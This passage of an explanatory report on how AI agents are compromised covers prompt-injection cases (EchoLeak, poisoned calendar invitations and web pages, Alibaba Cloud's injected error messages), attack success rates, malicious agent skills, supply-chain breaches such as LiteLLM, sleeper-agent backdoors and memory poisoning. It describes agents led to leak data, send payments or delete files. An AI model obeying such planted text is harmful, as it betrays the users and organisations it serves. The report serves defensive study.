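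Microsoft had a filter for recognising prompt injection and other controls meant to stop data from leaving, but Aim's researchers got past all of them. Copilot could not send email by itself, but data could leave through the way the application displayed its answer. The employee would have seen nothing that pointed to the attacker's email. An assistant that can only read and reply can therefore still leak data, which is easy to overlook when deciding which agents are low-risk.

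Aim reported the flaw privately. Microsoft attempted a fix in April 2025, found further problems in May and completed the repair that month. On 11 June, Microsoft published an advisory that rated the flaw critical, and Aim published its research. Microsoft made the change on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install. That is an advantage over the firewalls through which Volt Typhoon entered American networks, whose owners usually have to install patches themselves, but it also meant that customers could only wait for Microsoft. Gruss thought five months was a very long time for a flaw of this kind, and said it took that long partly because the problem was new.

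There is no sign that anyone used EchoLeak against a real victim. Microsoft told Goldman that it had not affected customers. CISA's assessment of 14 June 2025, reproduced in the public vulnerability database GCVE (2025), lists exploitation as "none". CISA also judged that an attacker could automate the attack and that its technical impact would be total. Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first "real-world" exploit of its type, but on the evidence so far it was a researcher's demonstration on a real product. It is still worrying because so many organisations used that product.

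### Calendar invitations and public code

Criminals have used calendar invitations for phishing for years, usually by including a link to a fake login page. The victim still has to click the link. Proofpoint found a tool for sale on underground forums that writes invitations with instructions for an AI agent in what looks like the meeting's agenda. In Proofpoint's example, the invitation appeared in the recipient's calendar before they accepted it. An agent asked to summarise the week's meetings would read the agenda, including its instruction to upload financial data.

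The same sellers offer generators for emails, PDF files and web pages, with subscriptions starting at about $150 a month. They also plan to put instructions for agents into online advertisements, which would let them reach visitors to websites they don't control. Proofpoint describes the methods as experimental and doubts that an agent would process the text in one of the PDFs as the seller intended. *Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) notes that Proofpoint had not established that the methods were being widely exploited.

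The price is low enough for almost any criminal to afford the tools, but it may also mean they are unreliable, since a seller could probably charge far more for a product that reliably stole the contents of companies' file stores. State groups are unlikely to need such a service because they can pay people to write their own text. Still, the market shows that some criminals now expect enough agents to be reading email for an attack on them to be profitable.

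Coding agents face a similar problem when they work with public code. Anyone can report a bug in a public GitHub project, and developers increasingly ask agents to read these reports and fix the problems. In May 2025 researchers at Invariant Labs, a security company, demonstrated that a stranger could plant a report that misled an agent connected to a developer's GitHub account. The agent fetched information from the developer's private projects, which the stranger could not access, and posted it in the public one.

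This was also a demonstration, and Invariant reported no victims. Gruss told Goldman that Aim's earlier research on coding agents had gone further and run malicious code on developers' machines. That would be more valuable to a state group. TraderTraitor had to trick both engineers whose computers it infected at Binance into running something themselves, whereas a coding agent may run programs many times a day as part of its job.

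### Planted text on the public web

Researchers have also looked for text that people have planted for agents to read. In April 2026 Google published a search of Common Crawl, an archive that saves two to three billion web pages each month. Its researchers first looked for phrases common in prompt injections, then had a Gemini model judge whether the text seemed out of place on the page, and finally checked the results by hand. Most of the initial matches were false alarms, because people who write about prompt injection quote the same phrases.

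Many of the genuine cases were fairly harmless. Some website owners tried to change visiting assistants' tone as a joke, and others tried to influence how an assistant summarised the page or to get it to recommend their business over competitors. Many owners told AI systems not to crawl their sites, and one tried to lure agents to a page that never finishes loading. Google found only a small number of attempts to steal data, and some instructions to delete files on the user's computer. It thought most of these were experiments or pranks by individual website owners, and it did not find significant use of the more advanced methods that researchers had published in 2025.

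The malicious category grew by 32 percent between November 2025 and February 2026. Google gives no absolute count, so only the direction of the trend is informative. The rise could have been from 25 pages to 33 or from 25,000 to 33,000.

Forcepoint, a security company, published a smaller collection the same month. Sewani's *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild* describes ten live web pages that the company found by searching its monitoring data for four stock phrases. One page tried to get agents with payment access to send $5,000 through PayPal, and another sought donations. Others tried to get agents to reveal an access key, delete files or increase a website's traffic.

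Sewani's ten pages don't fully support his conclusions that attackers are actively weaponising prompt injection across the web and that similar text on several sites suggests organised tooling. One page contains a request for a poem about corn, another an instruction for an assistant to keep mentioning cows, and a third is labelled "AI funnies". Pranksters copying each other's jokes would explain the similar wording just as well. Sewani identifies no victim. He also doesn't say how many pages the search covered, so the ten pages can't be used to estimate how common such text is.

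Some attempts are more serious. Proofpoint cites a scam page, found earlier in 2026 by Palo Alto Networks' security research team, Unit 42, that contained text meant to get AI advertising reviewers to approve it. The attacker had an obvious commercial motive and was targeting a specific kind of AI system. In July, *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) reported that the security company Zscaler had found websites with hidden text intended to make agents send cryptocurrency payments.

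None of this reveals much about state groups. Both April studies searched for well-known phrases, which a careful attacker would avoid, and Common Crawl contains no private email and very little social media. If a state group sent one message to one official's agent, these searches would miss it.

### Alibaba Cloud's prompts to its customers' agents

Nobody can be sure who wrote most planted text or why, but in December 2026 Alibaba Cloud, a large Chinese provider of computing services, admitted to sending such text to an AI agent. The Hacker News' *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (2026) reports that a developer was using the company's official command-line tool through an agent when ordinary requests began to fail. Some of the error messages contained a long English passage asking the agent for information about its user and itself.

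The passage asked for the computer's login name, the user's email address for code contributions, the public internet address and the location of the project's code. It also asked which agent and model were running, what task and instructions the agent had, and which tools it could use. The developer pointed out that the requests needed none of this.

Alibaba Cloud responded on 2 December that the passage was a security measure meant to distinguish suspicious traffic from normal use. It said the agent's frequent requests had triggered a control against automated abuse, and it promised to stop sending such countermeasures as prompts. The explanation is plausible, but it doesn't fully account for the developer's tests, in which a single request could produce the passage if it carried the official tool's exact identifier. The Hacker News suggests that the earlier heavy use may have had a lasting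 effect on the developer's setup.

The developer supplied none of the information, and there is no evidence that any other agent did or that the Chinese state was involved. The technical findings come mostly from one person's computer, and another forum user could not reproduce them, but the company's admission settles the main point.

In this case, the text came from a supplier the developer had good reason to trust, so advice to keep agents away from strangers' emails and unfamiliar websites would not have helped. The connection's valid security certificate confirmed that the response came from Alibaba Cloud, but not that its contents were safe for an agent to follow. The list of questions would also be useful to an intruder, since it covers who is using an agent, what the agent is doing and what it can do. Alibaba Cloud had sent those questions in ordinary error messages, and they became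 public only because one customer looked closely.

### Attack success rates

Attack success rates for a single model can range from zero to nearly 80 percent, depending on the test. VentureBeat took both figures from the system card (a developer's report on a model's tests) for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, published in February 2026. In a restricted coding environment, all 200 attempts failed, even without additional safeguards. When the model operated a computer through its screen, with extended thinking on and no safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8 percent of the time. After 200 attempts, the rate was 78.6 percent, and safeguards reduced it only to 57.1 percent.

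Any report of a success rate therefore has to include the number of attempts. If each attempt succeeded independently with probability $p$, the chance of at least one success in $k$ attempts would be $1-(1-p)^k$. With $p = 0.178$, that chance is about 95 percent after 15 attempts and nearly 100 percent after 200. The measured 78.6 percent is well below that, which suggests that some test cases were easy to attack while nearly every attempt failed on others. For the same reason, nobody can reliably convert a rate for 15 attempts into a rate for one.

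Public contests provide a different kind of figure, because hundreds of people compete to find text that works and change their approach when it fails. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes a contest in which almost 2,000 participants made about 1.8 million attempts against 22 models. More than 62,000 attempts succeeded, or about 3.4 percent. Indirect injection worked better than direct injection. In attempts to obtain confidential information, indirect attacks succeeded 29.8 percent of the time on average, compared with 7.8 percent for direct attacks. Both averages are far above 3.4 percent, so attempts must be counted or weighted differently in the two places. When the researchers tried a selected set of attacks, ten tries were enough to break nearly every rule they tested on most of the models.

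*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (He and Zharmagambetov, 2026) describes a later contest focused on indirect injection, in which 464 participants made 272,000 attempts against 13 models. The 41 scenarios covered tool use, coding and operating a computer. Participants had to make an agent do something harmful without its user noticing. They succeeded 8,648 times, or in about 3.2 percent of attempts. Every model failed at least some of the time, with attack success rates ranging from 0.5 percent for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 percent for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

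The 3.4 percent and 3.2 percent rates are not directly comparable, because the earlier contest included direct attacks, used other models and had different goals. Models also improved between the contests while the participants gained experience, and those changes push the rate in opposite directions, so similar rates don't mean that nothing improved.

By July 2026, developers were reporting much lower success rates for prompt injection attacks. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* gives Anthropic's results for Claude Opus 5. On a test by the security company Gray Swan, attackers succeeded 2.0 percent of the time after 15 attempts, compared with 5.5 percent for the earlier Opus 4.8. No attack succeeded in 129 scenarios with a browser agent.

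| Model | Conditions | Attempts | Attack success rate | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22 models | 2025 contest, direct and indirect injection | About 1.8 million in total | About 3.4% | *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Later contest, indirect injection only | Share of 272,000 across 13 models | 8.5% | He and Zharmagambetov |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Same contest | Share of the same 272,000 | 0.5% | He and Zharmagambetov |
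| Claude Opus 4.6 | Restricted coding, no safeguards | 200 | 0% | VentureBeat |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Computer use through the screen, no safeguards | 1 | 17.8% | VentureBeat |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Same, no safeguards | 200 | 78.6% | VentureBeat |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Same, with safeguards | 200 | 57.1% | VentureBeat |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Gray Swan's test | 15 | 5.5% | The Decoder |
| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan's test | 15 | 2.0% | The Decoder |
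| Claude Opus 5 | Browser agent | 129 scenarios | 0% | The Decoder |

Developers have since released newer versions of every model in the table, so none of these rates is current. Only the two Gray Swan results for Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 are reasonably comparable, and they show a clear improvement. Anthropic's next flagship, Fable 5.1, also resisted indirect injection better, according to *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a review of its September system card. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) shows that the November card for Fable 5.2 again has a section on prompt injection in agents, and readers can look in that card for the company's current rates.

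In August, tests of an OpenAI model found the same weak point as the 2025 contest. TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6, which OpenAI has since replaced, rarely failed when an attack came through the chat but failed more often when it came through tools or outside content. A buyer who saw only the chat result would think the model safer as an agent than it was.

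Even if the 129 scenarios were a random sample of everything a browser agent might meet, Opus 5's zero failures would be consistent with a true failure rate of up to about 2.3 percent, at 95 percent confidence. But Anthropic chose the scenarios rather than sampling them at random, and a determined attacker would look for whatever the test left out. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) similarly warns about its alignment tests that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings."

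Even at a success rate of 0.5 percent per attempt, 1,000 independent attempts would produce about five successes and a better than 99 percent chance of at least one. But real attempts are not independent. If an attacker sends the same text to 1,000 agents that run on the same model, the text may fail on nearly all of them or work on nearly all. A state group can also test its attacks where the target won't see the failures. Aim's researchers studied Copilot for three months before they had an attack that worked, and a government could pay a team to work on a product for much longer.

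Gray Swan has begun to test conditions closer to those such a team would face. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), published in November by the AI developer Reflection, describes a three-week public contest with large prizes for indirect injections that work against production agents, including the software around the model. Gray Swan's regular contest, which it built with the British and American governments' AI testing institutes and several developers, had already run repeatedly between late 2025 and August 2026. In that contest, an attack counts as a success only if it causes serious and irreversible harm, such as stolen private data, destroyed files, a compromised system or an unintended payment.

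## How can agents be compromised through their suppliers?

An attacker who cannot get a model to follow instructions in untrusted text may still be able to tamper with something the agent already trusts. Companies build agents largely from other organisations' products, and a tampered product can reach thousands of customers through routine updates, as happened with SolarWinds' software in 2020. Some of these products now contain instructions for a model as well as code.

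### What an agent depends on

An agent that answers a company's customer email might use one developer's model, many free software libraries, a skill with instructions for handling refunds, a connector to the customer database and a chat service that another company hosts. Most of the suppliers of these components also have their own suppliers.

| Dependency | Who could tamper with it | What they would gain |
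|---|---|---|
| Model | Its developer, anyone who republishes or hosts a copy, or someone who plants text in its training data | Influence over the agent's decisions, perhaps only when a hidden trigger appears |
| Software library | A maintainer, or a thief with a maintainer's credentials | Code that runs beside the agent and can read the keys stored there |
| Skill | Its publisher, or someone who takes over the publisher's account | Instructions and code that work with the agent's permissions |
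| Connector | Whoever runs it, or an intruder in their systems | The data that passes through, and a way to send text to the agent |
| Hosted service | An employee, an intruder, or a government with legal power over the provider | Many customers' data and access tokens at once |

Most of these attacks are older than AI agents. Criminals have long published packages under names that resemble popular ones, stolen maintainers' passwords and broken into service providers. Agents are exposed to the same attacks because they are software, and they often hold more credentials than ordinary programs.

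Skills are the newer problem. A skill is built around a text file that tells the agent in ordinary language how to do a task, and it may also include scripts. *After the Party* (Xiong and Zhang, 2026) points out that a skill with little or no code can still have real effects, because the agent follows the text using whatever tools it has. *Do Not Mention This to the User* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that installing a skill for a coding agent typically gives the skill all the privileges of the user's account, with little scrutiny.

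A malicious skill may also be harder for a model to resist than a malicious web page, because people install a skill so that the agent will follow it. A model might refuse an openly harmful step, but a skill could disguise theft as a backup. Backups normally involve sending files to an outside server, so only the destination would reveal the theft.

Coding agents also install ordinary libraries without being asked. Sophos' *AI Security 2026* (2026) warns that this shortens the time between a package's publication and its first use, and that no person reads the list of changes in between. Maintainers and security companies catch some poisoned packages within hours. A developer who updates once a month would usually avoid these packages, but an agent that always fetches the newest version might install one before it is caught.

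### Malicious skills for OpenClaw

The personal agent OpenClaw runs on its user's computer, where it can execute commands, change files and use the network. Most users get skills for the agent from ClawHub, its public marketplace. In early 2026, anyone with a GitHub account at least a week old could publish there, according to *ASTELD* (2026), a paper on classifying agents.

Koi Security began auditing ClawHub in late January and disclosed a coordinated campaign on 1 February. VirusTotal's *From Automation to Infection* (2026) describes one of the skills, which posed as a Yahoo Finance tool. The file contained almost no code, and none of the antivirus engines that VirusTotal runs flagged it. But its setup instructions told users to download and run an outside program. On a Mac, that program was a variant of Atomic Stealer, which collects passwords, browser cookies and cryptocurrency wallets.

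In that case the skill deceived the user, and OpenClaw was only where the user found it. Other skills directed the agent itself to look for credentials in predictable places and send them to the attackers, according to *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026). The attackers wanted passwords, cryptocurrency, and keys to AI services and servers. They also inflated download counts and ratings so that their skills appeared above legitimate ones.

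Estimates of the campaign's size vary by date and investigator. Koi's first audit found 341 malicious skills among 2,857 (about 12 percent). *ASTELD* also cites a larger scan by Bitdefender, which found at least 824 among more than 10,700 (about 8 percent), and a later total of 1,184. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* attributes all 1,184 to twelve accounts, one of which published 677.

The share was far lower in two other registries, from which Liu and colleagues collected 98,380 skills in January 2026 and confirmed 157 as malicious, about one in 630. They ran 4,287 suspicious skills in isolated environments containing fake credentials, then manually examined the 762 that did something worrying. Each run lasted at most 60 seconds, so a skill that activated only for a particular victim would probably have been missed. *MalSkills* (2026) covers seven registries and confirms 400 malicious skills,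 262 of them in three registries that already had security checks.

In early February, OpenClaw responded by announcing that VirusTotal would automatically scan every skill published on ClawHub, using a Gemini model to read the instructions as well as the code. ClawHub approves skills that the scan finds benign, puts a warning on suspicious ones and blocks downloads of malicious ones. It repeats the scan daily in case a skill changes. OpenClaw conceded that this was "not a silver bullet" and that a carefully written prompt injection would not show up in a threat database.

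ClawHub grew from 33,399 skills in March to 65,175 in June. By then it displayed results from three scanners, and Xiong and Zhang found that the scanners disagreed on 23,702 of the 61,990 skills that all three had covered. Two reviewers with security experience then judged a sample without seeing the scanners' results. A scanner based on a language model caught 61 percent of the skills that the reviewers thought needed a closer look. VirusTotal caught 25 percent, and a scanner that searches for known patterns caught 22 percent. The reviewers also had concerns about roughly a quarter of the sampled skills that no scanner had flagged.

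These rates apply to 276 skills whose files the researchers could match exactly with archived copies. The reviewers flagged any definite concern, including careless handling of data, so the scanners may have missed less malware than the rates suggest. User feedback didn't make up for the scanners' failures, since about 78 percent of all listings had neither a star nor a comment.

*MalSkillBench* (2026) suggests why scanning is difficult. It contains 3,944 malicious skills, which were run to verify that they were harmful. The best specialised detector caught 98.4 percent of the attacks that injected code but did far worse on those that relied on instructions. Code scanners examine a skill's code and prompt-injection filters examine its instructions, but the harm may come from how the two work together.

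The attackers appear to be ordinary criminals, judging by what they stole, and nobody has publicly linked the campaign to a state. Google Threat Intelligence Group calls the method opportunistic, but thinks malicious skills are so easy to make and distribute that they could attract many kinds of attacker.

### TeamPCP and LiteLLM

A company that uses several AI models often puts a gateway between its software and the models' providers. LiteLLM, a popular free gateway, connects to more than 100 models. Applications and agents send their requests to the gateway, which passes each one to the right provider with the right key. A thief who gets those keys can use the models at the company's expense. An intruder who controls the gateway itself might also be able to read the requests, which would interest a spy more than free use of a model because they can contain whatever employees and agents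 are working on.

In March 2026 the criminal group TeamPCP compromised several open-source projects, including Trivy, a scanner that developers use to find security flaws. The group used Trivy to get into LiteLLM, and on 24 March two tampered versions appeared on PyPI, the main public library of Python software. Dholakia and Jaff report in *Security Townhall Updates* that these versions were online for about 40 minutes, although other timelines give about three hours.

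The malware took cloud keys and GitHub tokens from the systems companies use to build software. According to Google Threat Intelligence Group, TeamPCP made money from these credentials by partnering with ransomware and extortion gangs. Krebs on Security's *Two Alleged ‘TeamPCP’ Hackers Arrested in Australia* (2026) cites an estimate by the security company CloudSEK that the attack on LiteLLM stole secrets from more than 2,500 organisations. Some of the credentials TeamPCP steals belong to maintainers of other software, which lets the group poison that software too.

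TeamPCP also recruits other attackers. After the source code of its self-spreading malware appeared online in May, the group offered $1,000 to whoever used it to carry out the largest supply-chain attack, and said it would buy any useful access. In August, Australian police charged two men, aged 21 and 23, with 14 offences between them. Martin (2026), in *Australia charges two men for TeamPCP supply-chain hacking spree*, reports that police allege both were "principal participants". No verdict has been reported.

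After the March attack, LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) announced a new release system with isolated environments and stronger checks. In October an attacker still got in, this time through LiteLLM's own platform for running AI agents.

The company had accidentally published the platform's master key in May. It quickly removed the file containing the key and decided to revoke the key, but never did. On 10 October the attacker used the key to enter the platform, where agents proposed changes to LiteLLM's code. Wang (2026) explains in *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* that the platform held an access token belonging to the owner of the company's GitHub organisation. The agents needed only permission to propose changes, but the token gave control over every repository. The attacker used it to steal two engineers' tokens, and on 21 October published a malicious version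 of LiteLLM.

Releases normally needed approval from an account locked to a physical device in the office. LiteLLM had relaxed that rule the same week to get fixes out faster, so the two stolen identities were enough to start and approve the release. Wang notes that the owner's token would have let the attacker remove the rule anyway. The attacker never had to mislead an agent. The platform was a valuable target because it stored a token with far more power than its task required, a failure of least privilege that could occur in any automated system.

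The malicious version of LiteLLM was on PyPI for about two hours. The security company Wiz counted about 49,000 downloads, according to *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* (Martin, 2026). Automated systems may download the same package many times, so this isn't a count of victims. The malware ran whenever an infected computer started Python, even for programs that didn't use LiteLLM. Within hours, the attacker was testing stolen Amazon cloud credentials to see which AI models they gave access to. Criminals who do this usually want to run models at someone else's expense. The attacker has not been identified, and no affected organisation has publicly confirmed a breach.

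Sophos reports another attack on LiteLLM users in 2026. Intruders exploited a newly announced flaw in the gateway within 36 hours and targeted the databases that hold the providers' keys.

### The Salesloft Drift breach

Drift is a chatbot that companies put on their websites to talk to potential customers. Its owner, the American company Salesloft, let customers connect it to Salesforce, where many businesses keep their sales and support records. In August 2025 an intruder used Drift's access tokens to export data from the Salesforce accounts of hundreds of companies, including the security firms Cloudflare, Zscaler and Palo Alto Networks.

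Mandiant, which Salesloft hired to investigate, found that the intruder had been in Salesloft's GitHub account between March and June 2025, and later reached Drift's cloud systems and took customers' tokens. The exported records included support requests, which the intruder searched for passwords and cloud keys that could give access to other systems.

Sophos cites the breach as an example of how a chatbot's tokens can give attackers direct access to a customer's data. The intruder did not need to trick the chatbot. Companies had given Drift lasting access to their records because that made it more useful, and they now give agents broader access for the same reason.

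Google tracks the intruder as UNC6395, a label for activity it has not matched to a known group. People using the name ShinyHunters, which several extortion crews have used, claimed responsibility, but Google said at the time that it had no compelling evidence of a connection. Months of quiet preparation and a search for further credentials would fit either a state group or a capable extortion gang, and the public evidence is not enough to tell which it was.

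### What a state could add

TeamPCP's tampered versions of LiteLLM lasted only hours, but a state can pay someone to spend years preparing an attack, as may have happened with XZ Utils, a compression tool included in most versions of Linux. A contributor using the name Jia Tan did useful work on the project for more than two years, became one of its maintainers and added a back door in early 2024. Andres Freund, an engineer at Microsoft, noticed that some logins were taking about half a second longer than usual and traced the delay to the back door before most Linux systems had received it. Many researchers suspect a state because few others would spend so much time on an attack, but nobody has publicly established who Jia Tan was.

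Agent software projects would suit a patient infiltrator because they are young and change very quickly. Xiong and Zhang counted 2,151 changes to OpenClaw's code in December 2025 and 16,832 in May 2026. Maintainers probably could not examine that many changes closely, and they would welcome a helpful stranger who offered to share the work.

The clearest package compromise attributed to a state in 2026 involved axios, a library that JavaScript programs use to make web requests. Attackers posing as a real company befriended the library's main maintainer and infected the maintainer's computer during a fake online meeting. Two tampered versions of axios then appeared on 31 March and stayed available for about three hours. They installed remote-control malware on Windows, Mac and Linux computers. Google attributed the attack to UNC1069, a North Korean group usually motivated by money, and Microsoft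 also blamed North Korea.

AI agents seem to have been incidental to that attack. Developers use axios in all kinds of software, downloading it about 100 million times a week, and the malware did not target agents specifically. Any coding agent that installed axios during those three hours would have exposed its computer, just as a person would. North Korean groups have also published hundreds of malicious packages to target human developers through fake job tests. At Binance, AI was only the lure for the tampered download in June.

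These attacks could still give a state access to agents. A developer's computer may hold a coding assistant's settings, the keys to a company's models and the tokens for its connectors, and malware that copies everything will copy those too. A state group could also buy access from criminals. What TeamPCP stole from 2,500 organisations probably included material that would interest an intelligence service, although there is no public evidence that one bought any of it.

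States also have legal power over domestic suppliers. China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organisations and citizens to support intelligence work, and rules from 2021 require companies to report flaws in their products to a government ministry within 48 hours of discovering them. The American government can use Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act to compel American providers to hand over foreigners' communications. Both governments could therefore get data from a hosted AI service without hacking it. China's foreign ministry says the government has never required companies to collect or store data illegally, but this is only limited reassurance because the law itself requires cooperation.

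### Models from a rival state

A Chinese model could be a risk because it is easy for anyone to hijack or because its developer has hidden something in it. The evidence for the first is much better.

In September 2025 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, compared models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek with American ones. Agents running on R1-0528, DeepSeek's most secure model at the time, were on average 12 times as likely as agents running on leading American models to follow malicious instructions unrelated to the user's task. In simulations, the hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and gave away login details.

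CAISI, an American agency, was comparing American products with a rival's, and Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, presented the results as proof that relying on foreign AI was dangerous. Eric Hartford, a developer of open models, replied that the evaluation had portrayed ordinary weaknesses as a national threat without finding any back door or spyware. Hartford is right that a model can be easy to hijack because its developer put less work into safety training. But the finding matters to anyone choosing a model for an agent, because a hijacking does the same damage whatever the reason for the model's weakness.

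The test is also more than a year old, and DeepSeek has replaced the model. American models are not necessarily secure either. In the contest that He and Zharmagambetov described, attacks succeeded at the highest rate against Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. A buyer would do better to test the current model in the intended agent than to rely on its country of origin.

There is no good public evidence that a Chinese developer has deliberately put a back door in a released model. The most suggestive finding came from the security company CrowdStrike in November 2025. DeepSeek-R1 wrote code with serious flaws in 19 percent of cases when the request contained no sensitive terms, and in 27 percent when it described the user as an industrial company based in Tibet. CrowdStrike thought this was more likely a side effect of training the model to follow the Chinese government's political line than deliberate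 sabotage of certain users.

A hidden back door would be hard to rule out. In 2024, Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained experimental models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour. A tester who didn't know the trigger could easily have missed it, so a clean test result is only weak evidence that a model has no back door, whichever country the model comes from.

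Running a downloaded Chinese model on one's own servers prevents a Chinese host from reading the requests, but a model that follows planted instructions too readily will still do so. That weakness would also be a poor covert tool for Beijing, because Russian spies and ordinary criminals could exploit it just as easily.

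## How could an intruder keep access through an agent?

An intruder can lose access to a network when a stolen password expires or the security team wipes an infected laptop. To keep access to an ordinary network, intruders may add a program that runs whenever the computer starts or create a spare account.

State groups value persistence because every new break-in risks discovery and because they want to keep collecting new documents. A good hiding place for a back door survives routine maintenance and is somewhere defenders rarely look. *Another BRICKSTORM* (Yoder, Wolfram and colleagues, 2025) reports that since March 2025, Mandiant has investigated intrusions involving the BRICKSTORM back door at American law firms, software providers and other organizations. The intruders went unnoticed for 393 days on average, according to Larsen's *BRICKSTORM*. They often hid the back door on equipment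 that security software tends not to cover.

An AI agent offers several such places. The table gives their usual behaviour, although products differ.

| Where the influence sits | After a restart | After a password change | After a model update | What removes it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long-term memory | Stays | Stays | The text stays, but the new model may ignore it | Deleting the entry and whatever caused the agent to save it |
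| Documents the agent searches | Stay | Stay | The text stays, but the new model may ignore it | Deleting the document, its copies and its entry in the search index |
| Settings files and add-ons | Stay | Stay | Commands that the software runs itself still work | Restoring a trusted version in every copy of the project |
| Access tokens | Stay valid | Often stay valid | Stay valid | Revoking them at the service that issued them |

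### Memory and searched documents

An agent's memory is text that the software puts back into the model's input in later conversations. If an indirect prompt injection gets the agent to save a note, the attacker no longer needs the original email or web page.

Brodt and colleagues distinguish a saved memory, of the kind that ChatGPT and Gemini keep, from a hostile document in a store that the agent searches, such as a mailbox or shared drive. The memory can influence every later conversation, whatever the subject. The document has an effect only when a question leads the agent to retrieve it, but it gives an attacker one advantage because many employees' agents may search the same store.

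In 2024, security researcher Johann Rehberger demonstrated memory poisoning in ChatGPT by showing that a web page it read for a user could plant a false memory. OpenAI first closed his report as a safety issue rather than a security flaw. Rehberger then showed that a planted memory could make the Mac app send the user's later conversations to an outside server, an attack known as SpAIware. OpenAI blocked the route used to send out the data in September 2024, but an untrusted page could still plant a persistent memory.

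In January 2026, the security company Radware demonstrated a similar attack, ZombieAgent, on ChatGPT connected to services such as email and file storage. Brodt and colleagues class it as an attack on enterprise AI. A hostile email or file could change ChatGPT's long-term memory so that the assistant leaked information in later conversations. OpenAI had already restricted the use of memory and connectors in the same chat, but Radware found a gap in the restriction. Radware reported the flaws in September 2025, and OpenAI fixed them that December. Neither demonstration involved a real victim.

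An attacker may not need to send a document. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) cites an experiment called MINJA, in which researchers planted false records in agents' memories just by asking questions as ordinary users. The records reached the memory 98.2 percent of the time, though using them to cause harm later is harder. The experiment also assumed that all users shared one memory. An assistant that keeps each person's notes separate would be much harder to poison this way.

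Chu surveyed 116 papers and found no benchmark for attacks that last from one session to another. Readers may therefore learn little about planted memories from developers' published attack success rates. The search ended in April 2026 and largely excluded vendors' advisories, so companies may have run such tests without Chu knowing.

### Altered settings in coding agents

Coding agents load settings files when they start. These files can list the tools and outside servers an agent may use, and some can contain commands that the software runs automatically. An attacker who alters such a command doesn't have to deceive the model, because the surrounding software runs the command. Tenable, a security company, points out that developers trust these files as configuration while the model treats them as authoritative instructions. The files are often stored in the same folder as a project's code,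 so a colleague who downloads the project gets the altered settings too.

Extensions, which add features to a code editor, create a similar risk. Google Cloud warns that they often have broad access to local files and credentials, and that an attacker could tamper with them through a hijacked publisher's account or a malicious update.

Criminals repeatedly altered agents' settings in 2026, using descendants of a worm (malware that spreads itself) called Shai-Hulud. CISA's *Widespread Supply Chain Compromise Impacting npm Ecosystem* (2025) reports that the original worm compromised more than 500 packages in npm, the main public library of JavaScript software, and targeted GitHub tokens and cloud keys. On 11 May 2026 a version called Mini Shai-Hulud began to spread. Expel's *Mini Shai Hulud* links it to TeamPCP, the group that compromised LiteLLM, and explains that the worm changed the settings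 of Claude Code and of VS Code, a popular code editor. With these changes, it could survive a reboot and run again whenever the developer opened the editor. VentureBeat found that removing the infected package did not stop the worm, because the altered settings were stored elsewhere in the project.

Another worm, Miasma, reached Microsoft in June, and GitHub disabled 73 of the company's repositories. The Next Web's *Self-replicating Miasma worm hits 73 Microsoft GitHub repositories in supply chain attack* reports that the planted code ran when developers opened a project in Claude Code or Cursor, an AI code editor. ComplexDiscovery agrees on how the worm worked but attributes that behaviour to separate compromises of other projects, so the accounts differ on whether the 73 repositories contained that version.

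Microsoft also describes a variant of Mini Shai-Hulud that affected more than 400 npm packages. When the variant found suitable GitHub credentials, it could add altered Claude and VS Code settings to a victim's repositories. Those settings let it restart later and infect other developers who worked on the same code.

EconoTimes' *Suspected North Korean Group Turned Claude Code Settings Into Malware Route* (2026) summarises findings that Google Threat Intelligence Group published on 16 November 2026 about a suspected state group. The group targeted cryptocurrency organisations in North America and Europe with fake recruiters and imitation video-call services, and persuaded people to run a supposed technical fix. It also altered Claude Code's settings, and a later session of the agent fetched a back door called SOMBERMEME.

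Google calls the group MIDNIGHT NEPTUNE, which is its new name for UNC1069, according to Google Cloud's list of renamed groups. UNC1069 is the North Korean group to which Google attributed the axios compromise in March. The campaign is therefore a third case, alongside the Binance theft and UAC-0099's malware, of a state or suspected state group interfering with a target's AI. It is clearer than the Binance case in one important respect, because Google specified what the attackers changed and what the agent did as a result. EconoTimes does not mention any prompt injection. However, the attribution is Google's, and no government has publicly confirmed it.

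### Access tokens

An agent that works unattended usually holds access tokens that last for weeks or months. Some services cancel these tokens when the user changes the password, but many leave them valid to avoid breaking every connected program. Deleting the agent may not cancel them either. LiteLLM learned with its master key that deleting a file containing a key does not revoke it.

MIDNIGHT NEPTUNE also labelled GitHub access tokens as Microsoft Copilot to make them less conspicuous, according to EconoTimes. An administrator reviewing a list of tokens may expect to see Copilot there and not check further. This disguise becomes easier as a company connects more agents to its systems, particularly if employees can connect them without telling anyone.

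An intruder who steals a token can use it from another computer at any hour. That may be enough persistence for a group that wants a mailbox or a set of customer records.

### AI services as a command channel

Most intruders also need command and control, a channel for sending orders to a compromised system and receiving the results. Malware that contacts an unfamiliar server can attract attention, so intruders often hide their messages among traffic to well-known services. Google Threat Intelligence Group disrupted one such operation by UNC2814, a suspected Chinese group that used a back door to exchange messages through Google Sheets.

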